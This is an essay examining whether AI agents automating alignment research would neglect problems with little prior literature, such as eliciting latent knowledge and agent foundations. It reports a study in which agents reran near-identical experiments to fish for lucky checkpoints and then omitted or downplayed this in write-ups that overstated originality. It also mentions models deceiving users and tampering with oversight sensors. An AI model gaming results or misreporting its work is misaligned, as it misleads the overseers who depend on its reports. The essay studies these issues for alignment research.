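# Would automated alignment research neglect problems with little prior literature?

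## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, even where nobody can check the system's behaviour. Some researchers train models to refuse harmful requests, others look inside models for signs of deception, and others argue about what "doing what people intend" should mean for a system more capable than its supervisors. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI agents now do part of it. An agent here is a language model that can run code, search the web and take many steps without a person approving each one. In automated alignment research, such agents propose ideas, run experiments and interpret results with little human direction. An agent that does this work is an automated alignment researcher, or AAR, a name from experiments that Anthropic,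 the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2026.

Language models learn from text, and people have written far more about some alignment problems than others. If agents do their best work on problems with a large literature, a research programme that relies on agents could make much faster progress on those problems than on less-studied ones.

A sparsely studied problem is one with few papers, posts, datasets or worked examples. One such problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows but does not say. A model might register internally that a program contains a flaw while telling its user that the program is fine. Researchers have few results on this problem and no accepted test, since scoring a method requires some independent way of finding out what the model knows. By contrast, researchers have published many papers on reducing jailbreaks, which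 are prompts that trick a model into complying with requests it should refuse, and anyone can measure progress on public benchmarks.

### The plan to automate alignment research

The plan goes back to *alignment mvp* (2022), which Jan Leike wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI. The "MVP", or minimal viable product, is an AI system just aligned enough to speed up alignment research and so help align more capable successors. Leike's main reason was that the field had more promising projects than researchers, and automation would let an organisation make progress by spending money on computing power. Leike also argued that evaluating an idea is often easier than having one, so a person might pick out the best of a hundred or a million ideas that a model generates. Leike suggested starting with a language model that had learned from alignment papers and discussions on the web, so the plan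 has relied on existing literature since its first version.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch how such a programme might unfold. Developers first build agents that can do empirical work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing evaluations, and confirm that these agents are not pursuing hidden goals. The agents then help to gather evidence that the next generation is safe. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, developers hand them primary responsibility for the research. Early on, people set the targets and broad directions. Later, the agents devise new research paradigms and metrics, and people review the output much as a funder reviews work it has paid for.

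The risk of neglect at that stage depends partly on how involved people still are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP, whose quality may still depend on human supervision, from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Until hand-off, a human supervisor who looks over the whole portfolio can notice that nobody is working on latent knowledge, but afterward only the agents can.

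The researchers who built the first AARs, including Leike, expect automation to reduce neglect. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), observe that well-specified problems take up time that researchers could otherwise give to vaguer and riskier ideas, where human judgement matters most. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can work on the rest. In the two examples, agents would reduce jailbreak rates, and the people who used to do that would turn to latent knowledge. That is a reasonable hope, but the switch isn't guaranteed. Those people could instead spend their time supervising agents that work on jailbreaks.

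### How far automation has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives unusually detailed figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and where computing power goes. According to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work in August, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

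The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude models were therefore assessing Claude's own work, and the tasks came from model development in general. The 26% figure is a guide to how fast AI is taking over research, but only a loose guide to alignment research.

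In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls both numbers conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. At this one company, then, AI-run research devoted a larger share of its computing power to safety than research as a whole did. These totals don't show how the safety share was divided between problems like jailbreaks and problems like latent knowledge.

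METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. A speed-up on well-defined tasks is consistent with agents neglecting everything else, but also with agents speeding up all work when only the well-defined part can be measured.

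### Four claims in a chain

The worry holds only if four things are true: AI systems are better at researching topics that had more text in their training data, more research effort goes to the topics they are better at, solving some sparsely studied problems is necessary for safety, and nothing corrects the imbalance in time.

The closest published argument linking agents' skill to the amount of text available is Carlsmith's discussion of "data-scarcity". Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback, and such data can be crucial to automating a task. But Carlsmith is comparing alignment with other fields, and applying the point to differences between alignment problems needs its own evidence. Literature may also help while an agent works, as well as during training. In a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably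 Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the AARs start from a survey of earlier methods that four "librarian" agents compile for them. Evidence against the claim would be agents doing as well on sparsely studied problems as on heavily studied ones of equal difficulty with equally good tests. That comparison is hard to arrange, since a problem may have few papers because it is hard, and then people would fail at it too.

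Effort could follow skill in two ways. Managers could assign agents to problems where agents succeed, or agents free to choose could pick those problems themselves. The study by Chen and colleagues is a small example of people doing the selecting. They picked ten alignment failures, including jailbreaks, that were widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly show, and they named latent knowledge as a contrasting case that is hard to supervise. This is sensible for an experiment, but if every laboratory planned its whole research budget that way, problems with little prior literature would be neglected. The claim fails if budgets do not track what agents are good at, or if people move to the problems agents handle poorly, as Wen and colleagues hope. The standard economic argument for expecting people to move is comparative advantage, which holds that even if agents are better than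 people at everything, people are best employed where their disadvantage is smallest. Records of what human researchers work on before and after agents arrive would help settle whether this happens.

Neglecting an unimportant problem does little harm, so the claim also requires that some sparsely studied problems matter. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to think some do. Developers cannot safely test an advanced system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to infer its alignment from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internals. A reliable way to elicit latent knowledge would improve that inference directly, and much more than a lower jailbreak rate would. Chen and colleagues point to failures that lack benchmarks because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one, but that could become dangerous in stronger models.

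The best reply comes from Leike's plan, which requires only a system aligned enough to help find solutions, rather than solutions to every problem in advance. Wen and colleagues similarly expect that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance, would make it possible to work on problems that nobody can score today. If they are right, work on well-studied problems will eventually extend to latent knowledge. If a convincing safety case for an advanced system relied only on well-studied results, it would refute the claim of necessity.

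The last condition is that nothing corrects the neglect. The worry looks weakest here, because one adequate corrective would be enough to prevent the outcome. A funder could reserve money for sparsely studied problems, or a laboratory could assign agents to them. Agents might also write the missing literature. Wen and colleagues note that AARs record every failed attempt by default, and that these records could train later AARs. Carlsmith would use agents that are good at experiments to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual alignment research, which people judge mainly by argument. That research covers what alignment should mean, how to measure it and which problems matter.

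All of these correctives take time, and someone has to notice the gap first. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some tasks, including steering a body of research and judging whether it is broad enough. A corrective could therefore steer research in the wrong direction.

### Little literature, no agreed framing, no cheap check

Agents might still neglect latent knowledge even if the link between skill and text were clearly refuted, because they could do badly on it for other reasons. People who discuss the worry often conflate three features of a problem. It can have little literature. It can be pre-paradigmatic, which means that researchers do not yet agree on the framing, the methods or what counts as progress. Or it can lack an easy way to check proposed answers, such as a benchmark, a test or a proof checker that can score or verify them with little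 effort.

Jailbreaks show what a cheap check is worth. Chen and colleagues score a method by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the optimum is 1. A model that goes from safe responses on 60% of test prompts to safe responses on 80% has closed half the gap. Training takes about half an hour on one graphics processor, so an agent can try a method, read its score and try again. This is hill-climbing: improving a measured score by repeated trial and keeping whatever raises it. On latent knowledge an agent can propose methods just as quickly, but it has no trusted score to climb.

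Weak-to-strong supervision falls between the two examples and helps to pull the three properties apart.

| | Reducing jailbreaks | Weak-to-strong supervision | Eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Many papers | Young; the usual set-up dates from 2023 | Few results |
| Framing | Largely settled | Settled enough to share a metric | A proposal from 2021, but no agreed measure of progress |
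| Cheap check | Public benchmarks | Score against hidden correct answers | No accepted test |

The question behind weak-to-strong supervision is how people could supervise systems smarter than themselves, which nobody can test directly yet. The 2023 set-up uses a small model in place of the people and withholds the correct answers from the agents. The score, "performance gap recovered", ranges from 0, when the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, when it does as well as a strong model trained on the correct answers. This test made a new problem checkable. The reverse combination is common outside AI. Moral philosophy, for example, has an enormous literature but no set of correct answers to check new work against.

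More text would help if the literature is thin, and conceptual work would help if the framing is unsettled. If the main obstacle is the lack of a way to check results, neither will help much until somebody designs a test. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the second AAR study, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" but notes that benchmarks and auditing tools already quantify common failures. A research programme could therefore neglect latent knowledge because there is no test for it, while appearing to outsiders to neglect it because little has been written about it.

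### Choosing a problem and choosing a method

"Effort follows skill" is a claim about which problems get worked on. Much of the available evidence covers only the narrower question of how an agent approaches a problem once it has one.

In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike divided research into two kinds of work. The first is designing and running experiments, which Leike expected the machine learning field in general to automate. The second is deciding what to do, and Leike saw automating this as the particular job of alignment researchers. These decisions range from picking a research direction to picking the next script to run, so they include both problem choice (should anyone work on latent knowledge this year?) and method choice (to address jailbreaks, should the agent edit the model's internals or retrain it on refusals?).

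In the main experiments of both AAR studies, people chose the problem and the agents chose the method. The agents often used the same few familiar approaches, but they were still working on the assigned problem. Their narrow choice of methods would suggest that they'd neglect sparsely studied problems only if those problems tend to need unusual methods, or if the agents showed the same habits when choosing problems. Another internal Anthropic test has the same limit, because it used real research sessions that already had a subject. As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step at difficult points in those sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

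The choice of problems may be starting to shift to AI, though. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, says AI moves from collaborating to leading when it makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The 26% figure covers both these decisions and more routine ones.

### Share neglect and absolute neglect

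Share neglect means that a problem receives a smaller fraction of all research effort, and absolute neglect means that it receives less effort than before. Suppose the field spends 10 of its 100 research hours on latent knowledge before automation, and 20 of 1,000 afterward. Its share falls from 10% to 2%, which is share neglect, even though the work on it doubles.

Absolute neglect is more alarming than share neglect but harder to bring about. People, money or computing power would have to leave the problem, whereas Wen and colleagues expect people to move to it. Share neglect requires only that agents add more work elsewhere, which could happen without anyone deciding against working on latent knowledge. It does harm if the problem has a deadline, and it may well have one, because faster progress elsewhere can bring forward the systems that need a solution. If the time left shrinks by more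 than half, doubling the pace of work on latent knowledge won't make up for it. Chen and colleagues raise a version of this concern, warning that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

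## Which alignment problems have little written about them, and do human researchers avoid them too?

Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have goals, hold beliefs and choose actions. It already suffers from share neglect. Silva and Oduro (2026) find in *Whose Safety?* that its share of AI safety papers at ten major conferences fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of papers on it rose only from about six to about eight, while the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282. People made most of the choices about what to research, since AI agents led very little research before 2026.

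### How papers and researchers divide among topics

While measuring how safety research treats racial harm, Silva and Oduro also sorted safety papers by topic. One language model screened the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers for possible safety and ethics papers. A second model, given stricter instructions, confirmed 2,182 safety papers and assigned each a single main topic. Three topics made up 72% of these papers: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training.

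A model from another developer repeated the second step on a sample of papers, and its judgments of whether safety was central enough for a paper to count matched the first model's 85% of the time. Chance alone would produce much of that agreement, so the totals are approximate, but the gap between 761 papers on interpretability and 37 on agent foundations is too wide for the imprecision to matter.

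Conference papers are only part of the literature, because alignment researchers also publish preprints and post on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) covers a year of alignment preprints, forum posts and tweets, and sorts several hundred of them into research agendas. Its compilers spent about two hours on each agenda.

| Topic | Conference papers, 2020–2025 (Silva and Oduro) | Papers and posts, December 2024 to November 2025 (*Shallow review*) |
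|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 44 on sparse coding alone, one method for breaking a model's activity into readable parts |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 57 |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 10 |
| AI control | 2 | 22 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | No separate count | 9 |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | No separate count | 4 |

AI control studies how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Almost no conference papers cover it, yet the review lists 22 outputs on it in a single year. Language models also learn from forum posts and preprints, so counting only conference papers would wrongly suggest that control is little studied. Agent foundations has few conference papers and few outputs in the review.

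The review's compilers admit that they mostly captured work on problems "you can write a paper on already", which leaves out the least developed ones. A commenter also found that three entries in one section had invented titles, apparently generated by a language model, so small differences between agendas mean little.

Headcounts are similarly lopsided. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active technical organisations with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, of whom eight work at the three organisations that specialise in agent foundations. The author found organisations with an AI search tool, estimated staff numbers from their websites and gave each organisation one category, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. Commenters objected that the list misses many academics and Chinese groups. It probably also misses people at the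 large laboratories, because the *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 people work on just one agenda, adjusting models after their initial training. If so, the share working on agent foundations is even smaller than eight in 604.

The companies building automated researchers also concentrate their own safety work in a few areas. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 255 safety and reliability papers among 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. That is 20%, compared with 14% for universities, but the corporate safety papers cluster in alignment and in testing and evaluation.

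### Four sparsely studied problems

**Agent foundations.** The Alignment Forum overview *Agent foundations* lists basic questions, such as how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full. *My research agenda in agent foundations* adds questions closer to practice, including how to tell whether a trained model contains an optimiser (a process that searches for ways to reach a goal) and whether a powerful optimiser could be limited by its nature to one domain. The ten outputs in the *Shallow review* include formal work on how an idealised AI fails to treat itself as part of the world it reasons about. Few organisations fund such work, and critics complain that it makes no testable predictions about existing systems.

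**Eliciting latent knowledge** is hardest when a model can tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the extreme case nobody can detect the tampering, so researchers have no reliable feedback for training, testing or improving a method. The nine listed outputs are attempts to read a model's real beliefs from its internal activity, and another 11 concern detecting lies. Researchers can test such tools in cases where they already know the truth, but the problem matters most when they don't know it.

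Little has been written about **whether a safety technique keeps working on much more capable models**. The *Shallow review* places this question under weak-to-strong supervision. Its companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), estimates the number of full-time staff at 2 to 20. One of the listed papers looks for scaling laws that would predict how well oversight works as models improve. Another argues that oversight by AI weakens because capable models reason in similar ways. The much more capable models do not exist yet, so researchers can only test stand-ins. Wen and colleagues still assigned the problem to their AARs, which worked on it despite the thin literature once they had a score to raise.

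**The safety of brain-like AI.** In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) argues that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from and more powerful than a language model. If someone builds AI on that algorithm, safety methods designed for language models may not work on it. The headcount lists only Byrnes on this agenda, and the *Shallow review* lists six outputs. No such system exists to experiment on, and researchers who doubt Byrnes's premise have little reason to join.

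### Wentworth's argument: researchers look where the light is

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and their concepts, gives a harsher explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He says that most alignment researchers choose easy problems over those that plausibly stand in the way of human survival. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because the light is better there.

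Much of this neglect could happen without anyone deliberately avoiding hard problems. Wentworth imagines two new researchers with a few months of funding each. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets some small results and carries on. Funders can see Bob's progress more easily than they can judge whether it matters, so they keep funding him. When this happens across the field, most people end up working on easy problems. Wentworth thinks laboratories face a similar pressure to adopt whichever view of safety best suits building AI quickly.

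A third researcher, Carol, does avoid the problem. She reaches the difficulty of sensor tampering, wonders briefly whether she could do without trustworthy feedback, doesn't see where to start, and returns to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by adding an assumption that simplifies the problem, or by saying that her work will help align near-term systems, which can then solve the hard part. The second justification is close to the argument for automating alignment research, and Wentworth treats it as an excuse.

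Alice and Bob's story would also apply to AI agents, because a manager who kept funding whichever agents produced visible results would get the same outcome. Carol's story is about psychology and may not carry over to machines. Wentworth also blames recruitment through student clubs, and estimates that progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist. If lack of skill is the obstacle, a sufficiently capable AI might get further than most newcomers.

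Wentworth assumes that researchers mostly work on easy problems rather than important ones, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. The essay offers an explanation for this pattern but doesn't establish that it exists. The counts above confirm that research is concentrated, but they can't show whether the popular topics are the unimportant ones.

### Good reasons to work on something else

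One LessWrong reviewer of the essay argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. If a year's work would achieve something on debate but nothing on latent knowledge, then in this reviewer's view Bob does better to choose debate, even if latent knowledge matters more. The reviewer also says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of researchers in MATS, a training programme for the field. Another reviewer finds the account of streetlighting insightful but thinks researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

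Another reply, which applies especially to agent foundations, is that researchers set the theory aside because it described the wrong kind of system. Early work in the field often described an agent as an ideal reasoner with an explicit goal, but neural networks pick up their behaviour in training, and nobody can inspect one and read off its goal. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* extends the doubt to theory in general. It argues that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably come the same way.

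Reputation may also have played a part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed and promoted the agent foundations agenda. According to a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach would fail too. MIRI had ten technical staff until 2024, according to the headcount, more than all the remaining specialist groups together.

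Latent knowledge is a better test of Wentworth's argument than agent foundations, because researchers posed the problem with neural networks in mind, so mismatched assumptions can't explain its small literature. The point about tractability still applies. The disagreement is about whether more people would make any progress, which we can't learn from counting papers.

### Is alignment pre-paradigmatic?

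The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes how fields mature. At first, rival schools each build the subject from their own foundations and disagree about which facts matter. Kuhn's examples include the study of light before Newton and the study of electricity before Franklin. Eventually one achievement attracts most researchers and leaves them many problems to work on. It becomes the model for later work, and the field moves into what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles they can expect to have solutions.

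But Kuhn also thought that a paradigm can cut a community off from important problems that don't take the form of puzzles. A field that settles its framing might therefore neglect some problems more than before. Wentworth's complaint about alignment is similar. Wentworth had hoped that the field would become paradigmatic and speed up, but concluded that what paradigm there was had formed around the wrong problems.

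Parts of alignment now look like normal science. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes a "dominant paradigm" in how the field treats human values, based on a hand-scored review of 94 influential papers. The review started from four papers connected with training models on human preferences, each with more than 1,000 citations. Starting there made it likely to find a shared approach, but the citations show how many later researchers built on the same few achievements. Methods are also fairly uniform. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics.

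Other evidence suggests that the field has not settled. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no independent verification of results in any of the alignment papers it coded. Researchers also disagree about what "alignment" should cover. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two largely separate communities, one concerned with deception and existential risk and the other with present harms and social bias.

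So the label fits only some problems. Agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge still lack an achievement that most researchers would treat as a model, while training on human feedback has accepted methods and a steady supply of puzzles.

### Using language models for agent foundations

In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked, in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, how researchers were using AI for theoretical alignment work. A colleague of David Lorell, who develops this kind of theory with Wentworth, replied that Lorell was trying to hand something to a language model about once a day. According to the reply, the models worked best as a better search engine, finding known facts relevant to the problem. Sometimes they could combine several such facts into a technically dense proof. For anything new they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding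 words that made no sense together.

This is what we would expect if the worry about sparse literature were right, though it is one team's impression of the models available at the time. By a later version of the thread, coding agents had greatly sped up the team's programming. Someone asked whether two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, had made a difference to novel theory. The colleague was still testing them and saw improvement mainly in tasks that earlier models already did fairly well.

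In August, Lorell announced that frontier models had proved a conjecture that the team had been unable to prove. It concerns "natural latents", which *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses to work out when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Suppose the temperature roughly determines whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, the mirror gives you no more information about the skin, and once you know the state of the mirror, the skin gives you no more information about the temperature. The temperature is then a "stochastic" natural latent, because neither observation reveals its exact value. If both signals change at about the same temperature, either one reveals whether the temperature is above or below that point, so that fact is a "deterministic" natural latent.

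The conjecture was that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is almost as good. In the form that the models proved, for two observed variables X and Y and any latent V, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]

Here I(X;Y|V) measures how much information X and Y still share once V is known, and H(Γ|X) measures how uncertain Γ remains once X is known. Each side adds up the ways a latent falls short of the ideal, and C is a constant that must work for every distribution.

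In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof. Four months later they announced a proof of their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but two other researchers found an invalid step that they could not repair. *Redux* (Lorell, 2026) describes about a month of experiments with frontier models and the proof checker Lean, which ended in a proof with C = 1771. Others, also using AI, soon brought C below 7, showed that it must be more than 2, and extended the theorem to any number of observed variables.

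This proof came only five months after the verdict that models were almost useless for anything new, so such accounts go out of date quickly. The proof also counts against the idea that a small literature keeps AI from contributing to a field. But people had already found the question and stated it precisely, and Lean could check every attempt. Without that check, the models were hard to trust. One researcher spent weeks trying to get the same result from Fable but gave up because it kept finding flaws in its own argument. Another had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier, as Carol does in Wentworth's story.

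Lorell had not studied the proof closely when he announced it, and he hoped a simpler one would bring some insight. In 2025 he and Wentworth had expected the theorem to support nearly all their later work on natural latents. But one of the people who extended it remarked on having spent so many tokens (the units of text that models process) on a problem that did not seem particularly important to the wider research agenda.

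## Does an AI system's research skill depend on how much has been written?

Researchers have confirmed by experiment that language models recall a fact better when more has been written about it. The evidence about research skill is much weaker. An agent working on latent knowledge has to know what earlier researchers tried, but it also has to come up with a new method, test it properly and notice if it fails. A larger literature would help with the first of these tasks and might help little with the others.

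### How a model learns common and rare facts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. If we group the predictions by the fact or pattern they depend on, that average is

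L = Σ fₖ × ℓₖ

where fₖ is the share of predictions that depend on pattern k, and ℓₖ is the average loss on those predictions. Getting better at a common pattern therefore reduces L far more than getting equally better at a rare one.

Suppose 10,000 training documents mention that Dante was born in Florence, and only 10 mention where some minor poet was born. Developers usually train a model on each document about once, so the model gets roughly a thousand times as many chances to learn Dante's birthplace. The model also has limited parameters for storing what it learns, and later training can erase a fact that came up only a few times.

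*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2022) measured how strong this effect is. For each of thousands of trivia questions, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. That is roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. The counts are approximate because only about 60% of the documents the researchers checked by hand contained information useful for answering the question.

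Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so the researchers also tested whether having more relevant documents in the training data caused the higher accuracy. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but barely changed on those that had few, most of which the model had already got wrong.

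Human raters did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which also counts against the idea that rare facts are harder. Unlike the models, the raters could see the relevant Wikipedia text, but models given the right paragraph also did better on the rare questions.

Neither collecting text from more places nor building bigger models looked like a promising remedy. The five text collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared mostly covered the same facts thinly. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, the researchers estimated that matching people on rare questions through size alone would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM.

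The forecast extends so far beyond the data that its exact figure is unreliable, and developers have since improved models in other ways. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of later work, finds that models still fail on rare and specialised knowledge, even though scaling has raised their average performance.

### Rare tasks as well as rare facts

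Research takes more than recall, so it matters whether models also do worse at rare *tasks*. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that they would, because next-word prediction would affect everything a model does. Their tests are useful because they compare common and rare versions of a task that are about equally difficult.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 12 is no harder than undoing a shift of 13, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius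 to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake with 7/5 and 31. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare version.

GPT-4 also did worse when the correct *answer* was an unlikely piece of text. With a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A researcher can describe a completely new method in ordinary sentences, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that an AI system would do worse at research where the right answer is something nobody has written before.

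Programming could provide a more practical test, since you can set the same exercise in a popular language and an obscure one. *CoLoTa* (2025), which introduces a set of commonsense reasoning questions about obscure people and things, cites the nearest result, from Zhou and colleagues. Models with strong coding skills did considerably worse on programming tasks where the correct label was uncommon in the data. Uncommon labels may also be harder to get right, so this result doesn't separate rarity from difficulty as cleanly as the ciphers do.

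*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) tested whether models could identify incorrect claims, and GPT-4's performance was 21% lower on claims to which language models assign low probability. *CoLoTa* notes that most earlier studies of rare knowledge tested recall of facts rather than reasoning.

These numbers describe GPT-4 in 2023. An agent that can write a few lines of code can undo a shift of 12 as easily as a shift of 13. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, August 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a cipher of 64 numbers that had gone unsolved for about 370 years. The model solved it in 44 minutes without help. It used three clues: each line had 32 numbers, the cipher came straight after a list of 32 declarations in the same book, and an accompanying poem hinted at where to look. We can't tell from one success how often such attempts fail, but the model clearly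 didn't need to see many examples of that cipher first.

### What weakens the link

**Letting models search while they work** is the best-tested remedy. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models the right paragraph removed their disadvantage on questions about rare subjects. Even a keyword search of Wikipedia helped a lot, although it worked slightly less well for rare subjects. The librarian agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments do something similar for alignment papers.

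A small literature may even be easier to use in this way. An agent can read all nine of the year's listed outputs on eliciting latent knowledge, but it could hardly read everything on interpretability. It still can't look up a method that nobody has written down.

**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** reduces the need for human text in a different way. Developers set a model tasks whose answers software can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its parameters to make the successful approaches more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it can in principle become good at something people have written very little about. However, it has to succeed occasionally at the start, and the check has to be reliable. This training could make agents better at reducing jailbreaks, where a benchmark can score the results, without helping much with research on latent knowledge.

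**Synthetic data** is text that a model writes for training or testing. *In Search of the Long-Tail* used logical rules to guide existing models in writing 108,000 statements across four domains, including many that the models would rarely produce unprompted. A developer could similarly try to add to a thin literature by generating worked examples of research on a neglected problem, but it would be hard to tell which examples are good. Logical rules can guide a model in writing simple statements, but somebody would have to judge the arguments in conceptual alignment research, and training on bad ones would teach the model to produce more of them.

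A count of papers on a problem can understate how much useful text exists, because AI systems can also draw on related fields. Very few people have written about natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture is a statement in information theory, so the AI systems that proved it could draw on decades of textbooks. Work on eliciting latent knowledge can likewise borrow from the much larger literature on interpretability. Pre-paradigmatic problems probably benefit least, because it is hard to know which literature to borrow from until somebody has restated the problem in the terms of a better-developed field.

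### Can agents invent a training method they have never seen?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how researchers at Epoch AI tested this. They asked agents to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently developed in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, but two newer models probably had.

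| Model | Had it seen SDPO? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline |
| Fable 5 | No | No improvement over the baseline |
| Fable 5, in a separate test | Yes, the researchers supplied the paper | Fell short of SDPO |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, in training | Highest score, using part of SDPO, but still short of it |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably, in training | Better than the two older models, but short of SDPO |

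Sol achieved 15% of the gain when methods were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous comparison gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Even the smaller improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both older models also reran almost identical experiments, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to do well. Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups made the methods sound more original than they were.

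When the agents couldn't find a new method, they fell back on existing ones, as we would expect if their skill depends on what people have already written. But there is a large literature on improving models after their initial training, and it wasn't enough for the agents to find SDPO. They were missing one particular idea, which can be a problem in any field, however many papers it has.

### Prior exposure or general ability?

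The newer models had seen the paper, but they were also more capable in general, so either or both could explain the gap between them and the older models.

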